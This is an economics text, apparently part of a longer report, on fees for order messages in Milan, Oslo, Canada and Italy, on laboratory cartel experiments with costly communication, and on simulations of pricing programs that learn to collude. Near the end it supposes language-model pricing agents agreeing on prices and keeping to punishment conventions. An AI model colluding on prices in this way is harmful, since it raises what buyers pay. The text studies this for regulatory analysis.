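An order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price. It waits in the exchange's order book until another trader accepts it or its sender cancels it. High-frequency traders cancel nearly all of their orders. Friederich and Payne (2015) report in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* that before Milan's exchange introduced its fee, one firm had an average order-to-trade ratio of 1,947, meaning it sent 1,947 orders for every trade it completed. A tax on trades would apply to only about one in 1,947 of that firm's orders, so regulators who wanted to slow such firms down looked for a charge on the orders themselves.

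Much of this traffic is ordinary business. A market maker has to update its buying and selling prices whenever news arrives, or a faster trader will accept the outdated offer. In Nordic data that Friederich and Payne cite, market makers sent more than 80% of all high-frequency orders. But some traders create a false impression of demand by placing orders they never mean to honour, and others may flood the exchange with messages to slow their rivals down.

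The head of Consob, Italy's market regulator, told a Senate committee in 2012 that sudden cancellations misrepresent how much is on offer and make manipulation easier. He also worried that the exchange's systems might not cope. The Oslo exchange argued that excess orders raise costs for all members, who have to pay for the capacity to process them. Canada's regulator, IIROC, runs on a cost-recovery basis and wanted the heaviest senders to pay for the computers that monitor them. These arguments concern manipulation and congestion, and a fee could reduce both without affecting a cartel.

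### A bill for 1,000 orders

Suppose a trader sends 1,000 orders for one company's stock in a day, each for 200 shares at €10. Ten of them lead to trades, and the trader cancels the other 990 within half a second. The trader's ratio of orders to trades is 100, and it stays at that level all month.

| Scheme | Free allowance | Charge | Bill for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan exchange, April 2012 | 100 orders per trade, counted daily | €0.01 per order, rising to €0.025; at most €1,000 a day | 0 |
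| Oslo exchange, September 2012 | 70 orders per trade, counted monthly | 0.05 kroner per order | At most 15 kroner (about €2) |
| Canada's regulator, April 2012 | None | About 0.022 cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade | 99 Canadian cents |
| Italian levy, March 2013 | Fast changes and cancellations up to 60% of orders | 0.02% of the order's value | €156 or €396 |

In Milan, the trader is exactly at the limit. If only five orders had led to trades, the allowance would have been 500 orders and the trader would have owed €5. In Canada, cancellations and trades also count as messages, so the trader pays 44 cents for 2,000 messages and 55 cents for the ten trades. Under the old system, which charged by volume traded, the ten trades would have cost about 22 cents.

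The Italian government's levy is much larger because it depends on the value of the order. *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe* (Flanagan, 2013) describes the half-second condition, and *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) describes the 60% test, which applies to each security each day. The trader would owe €156 if the levy applies only to cancellations beyond the 60% threshold, and €396 if crossing the threshold makes all of them taxable. Either amount is at least €15 per completed trade. The spread on large Italian shares averaged 0.15% in those years, or €3 on a trade of this size, so a market maker who had to pay the levy would lose money. France's half-second levy, which began in August 2012 at 0.01%, would cost the same trader at most €198.

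### How far messages fell

Milan's small fee greatly reduced the ratio of orders to trades. Consob's researchers, whose results Friederich and Payne summarize, found that only seven of about 90 member firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade. After the fee, the daily average ratio dropped from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and revenue fell to almost nothing. Yet the firm with the ratio of 1,947 would have owed only about €38 per trade and reached the daily cap of €1,000 after 27 trades, after which further orders were free. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms concerned were less afraid of the fee than of what Consob might demand next if they ignored it.

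Friederich and Payne found a much smaller change in their own data. They compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from other euro countries, over the two months before and the two months after the fee began, to separate the fee's effect from anything that affected all of Europe. Changes to the five best prices on each side of the order book were about 12% below the level predicted from the comparison shares, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Most of the orders that disappeared may have been far from the best prices, or a few extreme firms may have dominated Consob's average.

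The fall in message traffic is better documented in Canada, because the researchers could see which trader had sent each message. In *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) followed trading in 248 companies in March and April 2012. They classed 94 of 3,516 trader codes as message-intensive, and these produced 82% of all messages. Their traffic fell by 31% after the fee began. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports a fall of about 20% in high-frequency messages.

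A charge of 0.022 cents seems too small to explain this. IIROC divided its costs among traders after the fact, so traders did not know April's rate until the bills arrived in May. A trader who expected others to withdraw had to allow for paying a much larger share. The reform also more than doubled the charge on a typical small trade, so the message fee may not explain the whole effect. In both Milan and Canada, then, traders were probably responding to what the authorities might charge or do, and a pricing program that learns only from its recorded profit would not respond to such possibilities.

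The evidence from Oslo is weaker. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, report that the average order-to-trade ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 in autumn 2012, when the fee was in force. But it had already fallen to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, before the exchange announced the fee at the end of May. The ratio for shares with high ratios fell by about 11 relative to that for shares with low ratios, but this difference was not statistically significant.

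Jørgensen and colleagues also looked at each member's ratio in each share. Ratios that were above 50 in May were 36% lower on average by September, while those below 50 were 54% higher. They take this as evidence that traders responded to the fee, but one would expect much the same pattern without any fee. Ratios vary from month to month, and members selected because their ratio was unusually high in one month will mostly have a more normal ratio later.

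### Spreads, depth and who paid

Friederich and Payne found no change in Milan's spreads but a fall in the depth of the order book, which is the amount on offer at a given price. Depth fell by 20% at the best prices (about 40% for the larger companies) and by 30% across the five best prices. Prices also moved about 45% further over the ten trades after each trade. The number of trades fell by around 8% and their average size by about 6%. Someone buying a few hundred shares would hardly have noticed, but a pension fund buying a few hundred thousand would have paid more, while the firms that the fee targeted paid almost nothing.

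Capelle-Blancard compared 100 Italian shares with 120 German ones from 2011 to 2013 and found no meaningful effect of the same fee on liquidity. He too found less trading over a four-month window, but the effect disappeared over a longer one, so he thinks it may have been temporary. Friederich and Payne's results did not change when they extended their post-fee period to four months. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found spreads unchanged, and Capelle-Blancard's daily figures do not show how many shares were on offer at each price, how many messages were sent, or how large trades were. The loss of depth therefore seems real, at least for the first few months.

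Capelle-Blancard found that Italian shares became more volatile than German ones after the order fee, and less so after the 2013 trade tax. The euro debt crisis is at least as likely an explanation, because it hit Italy much harder than Germany and eased over the same period.

In Canada spreads widened by 9%. In the 2013 version of their study, Malinova and colleagues found that institutions building large positions paid wider spreads, while small investors who accepted the prices on offer paid no more than before. Small investors lost on orders they left waiting in the book, because prices were more likely to move against them after a trade. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version of the study, reports that spreads widened by 13%, small investors paid spreads 9% larger, and the cost of some institutional trades rose by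 almost 29%. Both versions found that trading became more expensive, but they differ on how much of the increase fell on small investors. The 2013 version also compares one month with the next without a group of unaffected shares, so another event in April 2012 could have contributed. American message traffic showed no similar drop that month, which makes a cause common to both markets less likely.

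The Oslo exchange's fee did not change spreads or depth, and no trader had paid it by the time Jørgensen and colleagues wrote. They attribute this to the fee's design, which counted an order only if the trader cancelled or worsened it within a second and ignored changes that improved the price or the quantity on offer. When a share rises, a market maker raises both its buying and its selling price. The higher buying price is an improvement, so at most half of the changes count.

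The limit of 70 may also have had little effect because hardly anyone exceeded it. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that it must have constrained members, because one member's ratio in a single share had reached 944. But they counted every message, including those the exchange excluded, so a ratio above 70 by their count may have been below 70 by the exchange's.

### Staying under the limit

A trader can avoid exceeding a threshold while keeping most of the behaviour that the fee targets. The trader in the example owes the Italian levy on 990 fast cancellations. If the trader leaves 390 of those orders in the book for slightly more than half a second, 600 fast cancellations remain, which is exactly 60%, and the trader owes nothing.

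Traders can also reduce a ratio fee by making more trades. In Milan each additional trade makes another 100 orders free, which is worth at least €1 to a firm well over the limit, so splitting one trade into several can save money. A ratio fee therefore encourages smaller and more numerous trades, whereas a flat charge per trade encourages bundling. This could explain the 6% fall in Milan's average trade size, though a simpler explanation is that traders deal in smaller lots because less is on offer. Oslo's exchange seems to have anticipated trade splitting. It counts an order that trades in several pieces as one, and does not count an order that leads to less than 500 kroner of trading.

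There is little evidence on how many traders settle just below a limit. In Milan the average ratio fell far below 100, which again suggests that firms wanted to avoid trouble with Consob. In Oslo the count runs for a month, so a member with a high ratio in the first half has a reason to lower it in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues looked for this in September 2012. Among cases with a ratio above 50 in the first half of the month, the ratio fell by 3% on average, and the median change was zero. They interpret this as a response to the fee, since ratios elsewhere rose, but the response is very small. Fee revenue can't show whether traders have stopped sending excess orders or learned to stay just inside the allowance, because the fee raises nothing in either case.

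Exemptions for market makers are harder to get right. The Italian levy exempted them, and Canada exempted some registered market makers but not the high-frequency firms that do the same job informally. Milan's fee did not exempt market makers. Because market makers send most of the fast orders, exempting them leaves most of the traffic uncharged, but charging them risks reducing liquidity. The American trading venue DirectEdge introduced a penalty for ratios above 100 in June 2012 and withdrew it three months later, after finding that it discouraged traders from posting offers at several prices, especially in shares that seldom trade. Exemptions also pose a problem for a regulator concerned about collusion, because they spare the traders who set the spread.

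### Where the trading went

Milan's order fee did not apply on rival trading venues, so high-frequency firms could have moved there, and a few apparently did. The Milan exchange's share of trading in the Italian companies fell from 81.7% to 78.7%, while the main exchanges of the comparison companies kept theirs. But Friederich and Payne found that depth also fell across all venues combined, so most of the depth lost in Milan did not reappear elsewhere.

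The Italian trade tax produced much larger shifts. From March 2013, buyers paid 0.12% of their net daily purchases on an exchange and 0.22% of those negotiated privately (over the counter). The tax applied to shares in companies worth more than €500 million and, from September, to derivatives. Capelle-Blancard compared the value of trading in Italian shares in the year before the tax with the year after.

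| Where Italian shares traded | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan exchange's order book | €424 billion | €458 billion | +8% |
| Other public order books | €96 billion | €113 billion | +18% |
| Dark pools and trades outside the order book | €95 billion | €154 billion | +61% |
| Over the counter | €445 billion | €88 billion | −80% |
| All venues | €1,060 billion | €814 billion | −23% |

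Over-the-counter trading in German shares fell by only 8% over the same period, so the tax is the likely cause. The other channels gained €109 billion in total, so at most about 30% of the €357 billion lost over the counter moved there. Some of this apparent shift may be relabelling, since the trade press noticed that firms had begun reporting deals to the exchange instead. The category that includes dark pools, which do not display orders before a trade, grew fastest.

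On the exchange itself, Capelle-Blancard found no lasting change in spreads. Trading in the largest companies dipped slightly relative to German shares after March and recovered when the tax was extended to derivatives in September. He suggests that some traders had used derivatives while these were untaxed. Because the levy on fast orders began at the same time as the tax on shares, his estimates cannot isolate the levy's effect.

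### Could the fees have affected coordination?

None of the four evaluations tested whether traders coordinated, but Friederich and Payne raise the possibility to explain why depth fell even on venues without a fee. Prices elsewhere may follow Milan's, or the same few market makers may supply every venue and keep the amount on offer below the competitive level, as Biais, Bisière and Spatt had found in American shares. Friederich and Payne could not tell which explanation was right because their data did not identify the firm behind each order.

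Malinova and colleagues' data identified traders, and one of their results helps to show whether collusion or higher costs widened the spread. They measured the realised spread, which is what a market maker has left after the price has had time to move. Suppose it sells a share at 10.02 when the midpoint between the buying and selling prices is 10.00. If the midpoint five minutes later is 10.03, the market maker has lost a cent. After the fee, this margin shrank while the quoted spread widened. It should have grown if the fee had helped market makers to collude, so the result points to higher costs. The measure is imperfect because high-frequency firms often close a position well before five minutes have passed.

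Fees could still weaken competition by driving firms out. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) examines the entry of 11 high-frequency traders on a new Canadian exchange over four years. As more of these firms traded there, spreads approached those on the larger Toronto exchange. The paper does not cover fees, but its results suggest that a charge high enough to drive such traders out would raise investors' trading costs.

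In a quiet market, a charge on orders affects the patience threshold much as a price-change cost does, because the market maker who undercuts a wide spread pays it. The effect is probably tiny when the charge is a fraction of a cent, and market makers have to update their prices constantly anyway. Oslo's rules largely avoid the problem because an amendment that improves the price does not count toward a trader's allowance. Undercutting and retaliation are therefore free, but a trader who offers a better price and withdraws it within a second uses up part of the allowance.

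## Laboratory cartels that had to pay to communicate

In a laboratory, economists can observe both messages and collusion, whereas an exchange can count its traders' messages but cannot see which traders are colluding. The economists pay students to act as competing firms, decide whether the students may talk and at what cost, and record every message and price. The experiments below measured collusion as prices above the competitive level or as agreements that players kept or broke. In the most direct test of a message fee, players sent fewer messages and charged higher prices.

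### Why expensive talk might help a cartel

Barbara McCutcheon's 1997 argument about costly meetings, mentioned earlier, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the two headphone shops agree to charge the high price, and to charge the competitive price for the next two periods if either cheats. As before, a shop earns 6 when both collude, 10 when it undercuts and 2 when both compete, and its patience is 0.95. A shop that cheats gains an extra 4 immediately but loses 4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.95², or about 7.4, in the price war. The threat of a price war is therefore enough to deter cheating if both shops believe it.

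If one shop cheats, the threatened price war would hurt the victim as much as the cheater. Calling it off would save each shop 4 in the first period and 3.8 in the second, or 7.8 in total. If talk is free, the cheater can apologize and propose a fresh start, and the victim does better to accept than to go through with the war. Both shops can foresee this when they first agree on the price, so they don't believe the threat, and neither has a reason to keep to the high price.

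A charge for meeting makes the threat of a price war believable again. If each shop has to pay 10 to meet, meeting again to call off the war costs more than the 7.8 it saves, so the war goes ahead. The first meeting is still worthwhile, because colluding is worth 80 more than competing over time. In this example, any fee between 7.8 and 80 protects the cartel. In the earlier calculation for a single message, a fee below 80 made no difference, but that calculation assumed the threat of punishment was believable. McCutcheon's argument implies that a fee in the protective range can make buyers worse off. She was writing about competition law, and treated a ban on discussing prices as a cost of meeting.

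McCutcheon thought the cost of renegotiating had to be substantial to sustain collusion, but Andersson and Wengström (2011), in *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, proved that any positive cost is enough if the firms are sufficiently patient. In their model, firms sell identical goods and compete on price. Without a cost of renegotiating, the only stable outcome is a price equal to the cost of production.

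The argument also depends on a punishment that hurts both sides. In the headphone example, the cheater could instead do penance by keeping its price high for one period while the victim undercuts it. The victim would earn 10 and would not want to renegotiate, and the cheater would accept earning nothing for that period in order to return to earning 6. The lysine cartel had a similar rule, which required a company that had sold too much to buy from the others. Penance is harder to arrange among sellers of identical goods, because whenever the victim is selling at a good profit, the cheater can charge slightly less and take the sale.

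*A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that if prices can move only in whole steps, the possibility of renegotiating does not rule out any important collusive outcome. This limit also matters for interpreting the experiments, because laboratory prices, like shop prices, move in steps.

### Free, cheap and expensive messages

Andersson and Wengström (2007) tested McCutcheon's idea in *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?* Pairs of players repeatedly set prices against each other, as two competing firms would. They could also communicate, but their agreements were not binding. Communication was free in one version of the experiment, cheap in another and expensive in a third.

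Players sent fewer messages when they had to pay for them, but their agreements were more stable and prices were significantly higher than when communication was free. A regulator who looked only at message traffic would have wrongly concluded that the fee had reduced collusion.

The result fits McCutcheon's prediction, but the reason for it is unclear. Andersson and Wengström (2004) presented the experiment as support for her theory in a working paper also called *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?*. In the published article, they still concluded that antitrust laws might serve the firms' interests, but said that the results did not support her mechanism. Free talk had not destroyed collusion either. Fonseca and Normann (2012) note in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that prices in the free version were still above the competitive level.

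One possible explanation is that a costly message shows good faith. A headphone shop that agrees on the high price and immediately undercuts it earns 10, compared with 2 under competition. That gain of 8 covers a fee of 2 but not a fee of 10. A shop that pays 10 to propose a price must therefore expect the agreement to last for more than one period, and the other shop can work this out. If the players in the experiment reasoned this way, the fee screened out insincere offers, which would help any cartel whose members don't trust each other.

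### Fines that players used against each other

A fine also makes communication costly, but cartel members pay it only if someone discovers the cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had pairs of players set prices from 0 to 12 for similar but not identical goods. Each player earned 100 if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9, the most profitable joint price. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20. Before each round, the two could discuss prices if both agreed to. In most versions of the experiment, players who did so risked a fine in every round until an authority caught them, even if they didn't talk again. Either player could also report the cartel.

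The fines reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged more, and the average price across all pairs rose above the level without enforcement. This rise in the overall average means the fines did more than discourage the less committed cartels, which would have raised the average price among the remaining cartels but not across all pairs. An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, which Bigoni and colleagues discuss, also found higher prices under enforcement.

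Players used the fine to punish cheating. When one player cheated, the other could report the cartel, even though both then had to pay. This punishment is immediate and, unlike a price war, can't be called off later. A plain message fee can't be used this way, because one player cannot make the other pay it. Bigoni and colleagues' result therefore supports McCutcheon's worry about fees less than it first seems to.

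Changing who paid the fine made a large difference. When the first player to report got a reduced fine, fewer cartels formed, and the average price fell below its level under plain fines, though not below its level without enforcement. The surviving cartels were more stable, apparently because players expected especially low prices after someone cheated and reported. When the player who reported instead received a reward, financed by the other's fine, prices fell to the competitive level. Unlike a flat charge on communication, a reward gives each cartel member a reason to fear that the other will report. A few players still formed cartels, mainly to collect the reward at their partner's expense.

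### Talk that kept cartels together

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a two-period game in which free talk should make collusion impossible. In each period, two players choose a low, middle or high price. In the first period, they earn 60 each if both choose the high price, but a player who undercuts with the middle price earns 114. In the second period, they earn 120 each if both choose the high price, 90 each if both choose the middle price and 30 each if both choose the low price.

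Cheating in the first period brings an extra 54. Moving to the middle price afterwards costs the cheater only 30, which is too little to deter cheating, but moving to the low price costs 90, which is enough. Once the first period is over, however, both players would rather earn 120 than 30. If they can talk between the periods, they should agree to forget the cheating, and because they expect this, they should not collude in the first place.

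In the experiment, collusion quickly collapsed without communication. It also collapsed, after a brief rise, when players could only choose from a limited set of messages. The set included threats, but collusion still failed because the threatened punishments were too mild. With unlimited chat before the game, collusion declined at first but later recovered. It was most common, and never declined, when players could also chat between the two periods, even though theory rules out collusion in that case.

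The chats suggest why. Players who sent a credible threat were 40% less likely to cheat, and those who received one were 26% less likely. Between periods, players did persuade each other not to punish cheating, much as McCutcheon had supposed, and the financial penalties for cheating were the weakest of all the versions with communication. But victims also used the chat to scold the cheaters, "with high frequency and great enthusiasm", as Cooper and Kühn put it. Being told off was unpleasant enough to discourage cheating, and scolding cost the victim nothing.

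*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) found that messages before a game made players more cooperative, but that the effect was much smaller if they could also talk during the game, as the renegotiation argument predicts. The possibility of a later conversation therefore seems to weaken threats, but experiments differ on whether something else in that conversation, such as scolding, makes up for it. A fee on all messages would suppress both the scolding and the renegotiation.

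The Sugar Institute, a real cartel, left unusually detailed evidence of what meetings can do. Fourteen companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States founded it in December 1927. Louis Placé, an executive at one of them, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its weekly meetings in 1929 and 1930. The refiners agreed on rules that made secret price cuts easier to spot, but they did not fix prices directly. For example, they banned quantity discounts and required every sale of damaged sugar to be reported, because a refiner could give a favoured customer a discount by invoicing good sugar as damaged. The margin between the price of refined sugar and the cost of raw sugar rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds from its level in the three years before. The Supreme Court struck down most of the Institute's practices in 1936.

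At the meetings, a refiner could give advance notice of a step that others might mistake for an attempt to steal customers. When someone complained of a secret discount, the members tried to establish who was at fault. They let most isolated violations pass, matched persistent ones in kind, and reserved harsh punishment for massive cheating. These practices reduced the risk of the mistaken price wars described earlier.

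A charge on each meeting would have made such misunderstandings harder to clear up. The refiners also had to keep meeting, because new disputes arose and no set of rules covered every way to disguise a discount. Their case thus resembles that of a cartel that pays a message fee every period, where only a very large fee deters patient members.

### Choosing what to say

In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, any communication made players liable. Under actual competition law, what firms say matters, and they can try to coordinate without saying anything incriminating. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, ran an experiment that let groups of three firms choose what to say. From the second round on, the firms could chat freely for 60 seconds before setting prices. As in the previous experiment, the competitive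 price was 3 and the most profitable joint price was 9.

In 50 of the 73 groups, a fourth participant played the competition authority. Each round had a 10% chance of an investigation, and a firm could also trigger one by reporting the cartel. The authority then read the chats, looked at the prices and decided on fines. A specialist in competition law later judged independently whether each firm had taken part in a cartel in each round.

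| | Without an authority | With an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of cartels, as the specialist judged it (0 to 1) | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Average price | 8.84 | 6.64 |
| Average price while a cartel was active | 8.96 | 7.82 |
| Average price otherwise | 5.46 | 5.71 |
| Share of chat that was explicit about fixing prices | 32% | 9% |
| Share of chat that hinted at higher prices | 4% | 10% |

In this study, the threat of fines reduced both the number of cartels and the prices they charged, contrary to what Bigoni and colleagues had found. An earlier version, *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2020), grouped the message fee with Bigoni and colleagues' fines as measures that had reduced cartels but tended to raise prices.

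Two differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. Firms in the newer experiment could chat freely, and without an authority their prices were already so close to 9 that enforcement could hardly have raised them. Bigoni and colleagues limited their players to a rigid format in which they could agree on a price but not on a punishment. Cooper and Kühn's results suggest that such a format excludes the most effective messages, so prices had room to rise when the fine served as the missing punishment. The newer experiment also tied fines to what firms said and did, so firms could lower their risk by talking differently.

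Firms shifted from talk that the authority punished to talk that it tolerated. They discussed product quality as an excuse for higher prices, or vaguely urged one another to go higher. But these hints were a poor substitute for explicit talk. When chat became available in the second round, the average price jumped from 6.29 to 8.46 in groups without an authority and stayed at 6.03 in groups with one. Among the groups with an authority, those that hinted more tended to charge less, whether or not they were also explicit. Andres and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the effect of fines on prices came from making talk less explicit, though the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

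One group tried to hide its agreement by flooding the authority with nearly 60 messages a round, which a fee per message would have made expensive. Two other groups planned to agree once and then keep quiet, but did not manage it. A message fee would favor that plan. Proposing a price of 9 outright would also cost no more than hinting at it, so a fee based only on the number of messages encourages short, explicit proposals, the kind that raised prices most.

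### Collusion after the talking stops

A fee that stops players from talking does little for buyers if the players can still collude afterward. Fonseca and Normann tested this with markets of two, four, six and eight firms selling identical goods. Customers would pay up to 100, production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. In most sessions, the firms first played without communication and could then chat for a minute before every round.

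| Number of firms | Average price without chat | Average price with chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Pairs of firms charged about half the maximum price without communicating, so a fee that stopped them from talking would have lowered prices but left a good deal of collusion in place. Groups of four gained the most from talking and would therefore have been willing to pay the highest fee. Fonseca and Normann calculated which groups would still find it worthwhile to talk if the expected fine were equivalent to 50 on the price, and groups of four ranked highest.

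They also ran six groups of four in the reverse order, with chat for the first 29 rounds and none afterwards. After losing the chat, these groups had an average price of 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because groups that never talked in either half averaged only 5.7 in the second half. Prices drifted down after the chat ended, and with so few groups the result is only borderline significant. But it suggests that a message fee introduced after a cartel is established may reduce messages long before it reduces prices.

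### Waiting for the other side to pay

A message fee can also create a dispute over who should pay it. Andersson and Holm (2013), in *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden*, studied this in a game where two players each choose which of two markets to enter. Each player earns 24 if they enter different markets and 8 if they enter the same one. Without communicating, they can't tell who should go where, and they can expect about 12 on average. Dividing up markets is a common form of collusion, but in this game neither player gains by breaking the agreement, so the experiment isolates the problem of reaching one.

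The players had 90 seconds to chat. Anyone who sent a message paid a single charge of 0, 3 or 5, no matter how many they sent. The first message came after 1 to 7 seconds on average when chatting was free, but after 34 to 42 seconds when there was a charge, because each player hoped the other would pay. Only one of the two players wrote in more than half of the games with a charge, compared with at most 2% of the free games.

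Even so, at least 96% of pairs communicated. Average earnings fell from between 21.5 and 23.6 when talk was free to 18.4 at the highest charge, still well above the 11.4 to 13.2 that players earned when they could not talk. Most of the loss was the charge itself. At the highest charge, about 57% of pairs had one sender and 39% had two, so players paid an average of about 3.4 each. Players in the same session had earned 23.4 when talk was free, so failures to coordinate account for only about 1.6 of the 5 points they lost.

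Andersson and Holm infer that penalties for proposing collusion may work partly because each firm waits for another to take the risk. The effect probably depends on charging only the sender of a message. If the recipient had to pay the same amount, neither firm would save anything by waiting.

### From students to software

The experiments are relevant to programs that can negotiate, such as agents that use a large language model to choose prices and messages on someone's behalf. The Q-learning programs described earlier do not send messages, so a message fee cannot affect them. McCutcheon's argument doesn't apply to them either, because they cannot talk each other out of punishments they have learned to carry out.

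If such agents need only one message to agree on a price, a fee will hardly deter them. The headphone shops complete a round every thirty seconds, so in 50 minutes they would recover a fee equal to their gain from 100 rounds of collusion. The fee for a single message would have to exceed a month's gain to take even a tenth of what they would gain in a year. A fee that large would also stop nearly every legitimate message between the programs.

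Cooper and Kühn's main result may not carry over to software. Their cartels survived free renegotiation largely because students disliked being scolded. An agent that aims only at profit has no reason to mind scolding, so free talk might undermine its agreements more than it undermined the students', and a fee that prevents renegotiation might do more harm by protecting those agreements. But a programmer can instruct an agent to punish any price cut for a fixed time and ignore all messages until the punishment is over. The threat would then be credible at any message price, so the fee would lose the effect that McCutcheon feared.

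Two developers could easily avoid the students' reluctance to send the first message by both programming their agents to follow a convention, for example that the shop whose name comes first in the alphabet always writes first. Agents can also store an agreed price indefinitely, whereas the students who lost their chat let prices fall over the following rounds. An agent may therefore need to pay for a message only when costs or demand change enough to make the old price unprofitable.

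## Simulated pricing algorithms when prices move less often

Many pricing programs never send messages, so a regulator who wants to discourage their interaction has to act on the prices themselves, by charging a fee for each price change or limiting how often prices change. Economists have studied such programs mainly in simulations, where they can inspect the programs' strategies as well as their prices. The simulations below measured how far prices or profits rose above the competitive level, and most also tested for collusion by checking how the programs respond to a price cut. Several vary the timing of price changes, but nobody seems to have published a simulation that charges sellers' programs for changing a price or sets a minimum time between changes.

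### The 2020 experiment

Most of this research builds on the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, whose Q-learning programs settled on high prices and punished undercutting. Two programs each sold their own product, and buyers could choose either product or neither. The share of buyers who chose product 1 was

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

Under this formula, known as logit demand, a seller who cuts its price wins some but not all of its rival's customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, and firms that maximized their joint profit would charge about 1.93. The programs chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so each had 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each situation.

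The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues then calculated the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main version it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

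To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round and then let both act as they had learned. In sessions where both had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then rose gradually, usually recovering within five to seven rounds. The original cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

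Programs without memory earned little extra profit, as one would expect if high prices depend on punishment. Programs that gave less weight to future profits also colluded less. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16%.

### Taking turns

Calvano and colleagues' programs set their prices simultaneously, whereas those in Klein's (2018) *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* took turns, so each price stayed fixed while the rival responded. Klein's programs sold identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and the seller with the lower price made all the sales. At a price of $p$, buyers bought $1-p$ units, so the monopoly price was 0.5. Each program's only input when choosing a price was its rival's current price.

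With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits are above the competitive level and neither program could earn more given the other's strategy. In 241 of these, the programs reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, a price war followed. The program that made the cut lost more in the price war than it had gained, and the monopoly price returned after a few rounds.

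Klein's results show that programs can collude with less memory when they take turns setting prices. When a program's turn comes, a rival's low price is still posted, so the program can punish it without remembering past prices. Klein concludes that simultaneous price changes would prevent collusion in his market if the programs could not use past prices. A rule that keeps each price fixed until the rival has responded could therefore help simple programs collude. Klein's results don't show whether taking turns raises prices, because his market also differs from Calvano and colleagues' in its demand and number of prices.

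With 25 possible prices, the programs mostly settled into Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. The table shows the cycle that Klein uses as his competitive benchmark, with seven prices.

| Move | New price | Lowest price on offer | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A jumps | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop B undercuts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
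| Shop A undercuts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Shop B undercuts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.139 |
| Shop A undercuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shop B then jumps to 0.67 and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed. The average combined profit is 0.122 a round, about half of what the shops would earn at the monopoly price. A shop that jumps sells nothing until its next turn, so each would prefer the other to jump. In Klein's simulations the same program always jumped, and its rival took advantage of this. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but almost none of these runs was an equilibrium, because the program that jumped could have done better with another strategy.

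A price-change cost would apply to every move in such a price cycle but not to a constant price. It could therefore replace the cycles with stable prices, which might well be higher on average.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Critics doubt that these programs collude at all. In a paper for the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced Calvano and colleagues' market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that they could examine all 256 pairs of strategies. They found only three equilibria:

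- Both programs always charge the low price.
- Both charge the high price until one of them cuts it, and then charge the low price for good.
- Both charge the high price after any round in which their prices matched, and the low price otherwise. This strategy punishes a cut for one round and then forgives it.

In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended up with the forgiving strategy, 2.4% with permanent punishment and 3.6% with low prices. The other 53% or so settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that strategies without any reward or punishment scheme can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut.

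They cite related criticism from Abada and Lambin, who attribute "seemingly collusive" prices partly to too little experimentation, and from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that prices become competitive if programs also calculate what they would have earned at the prices they did not choose.

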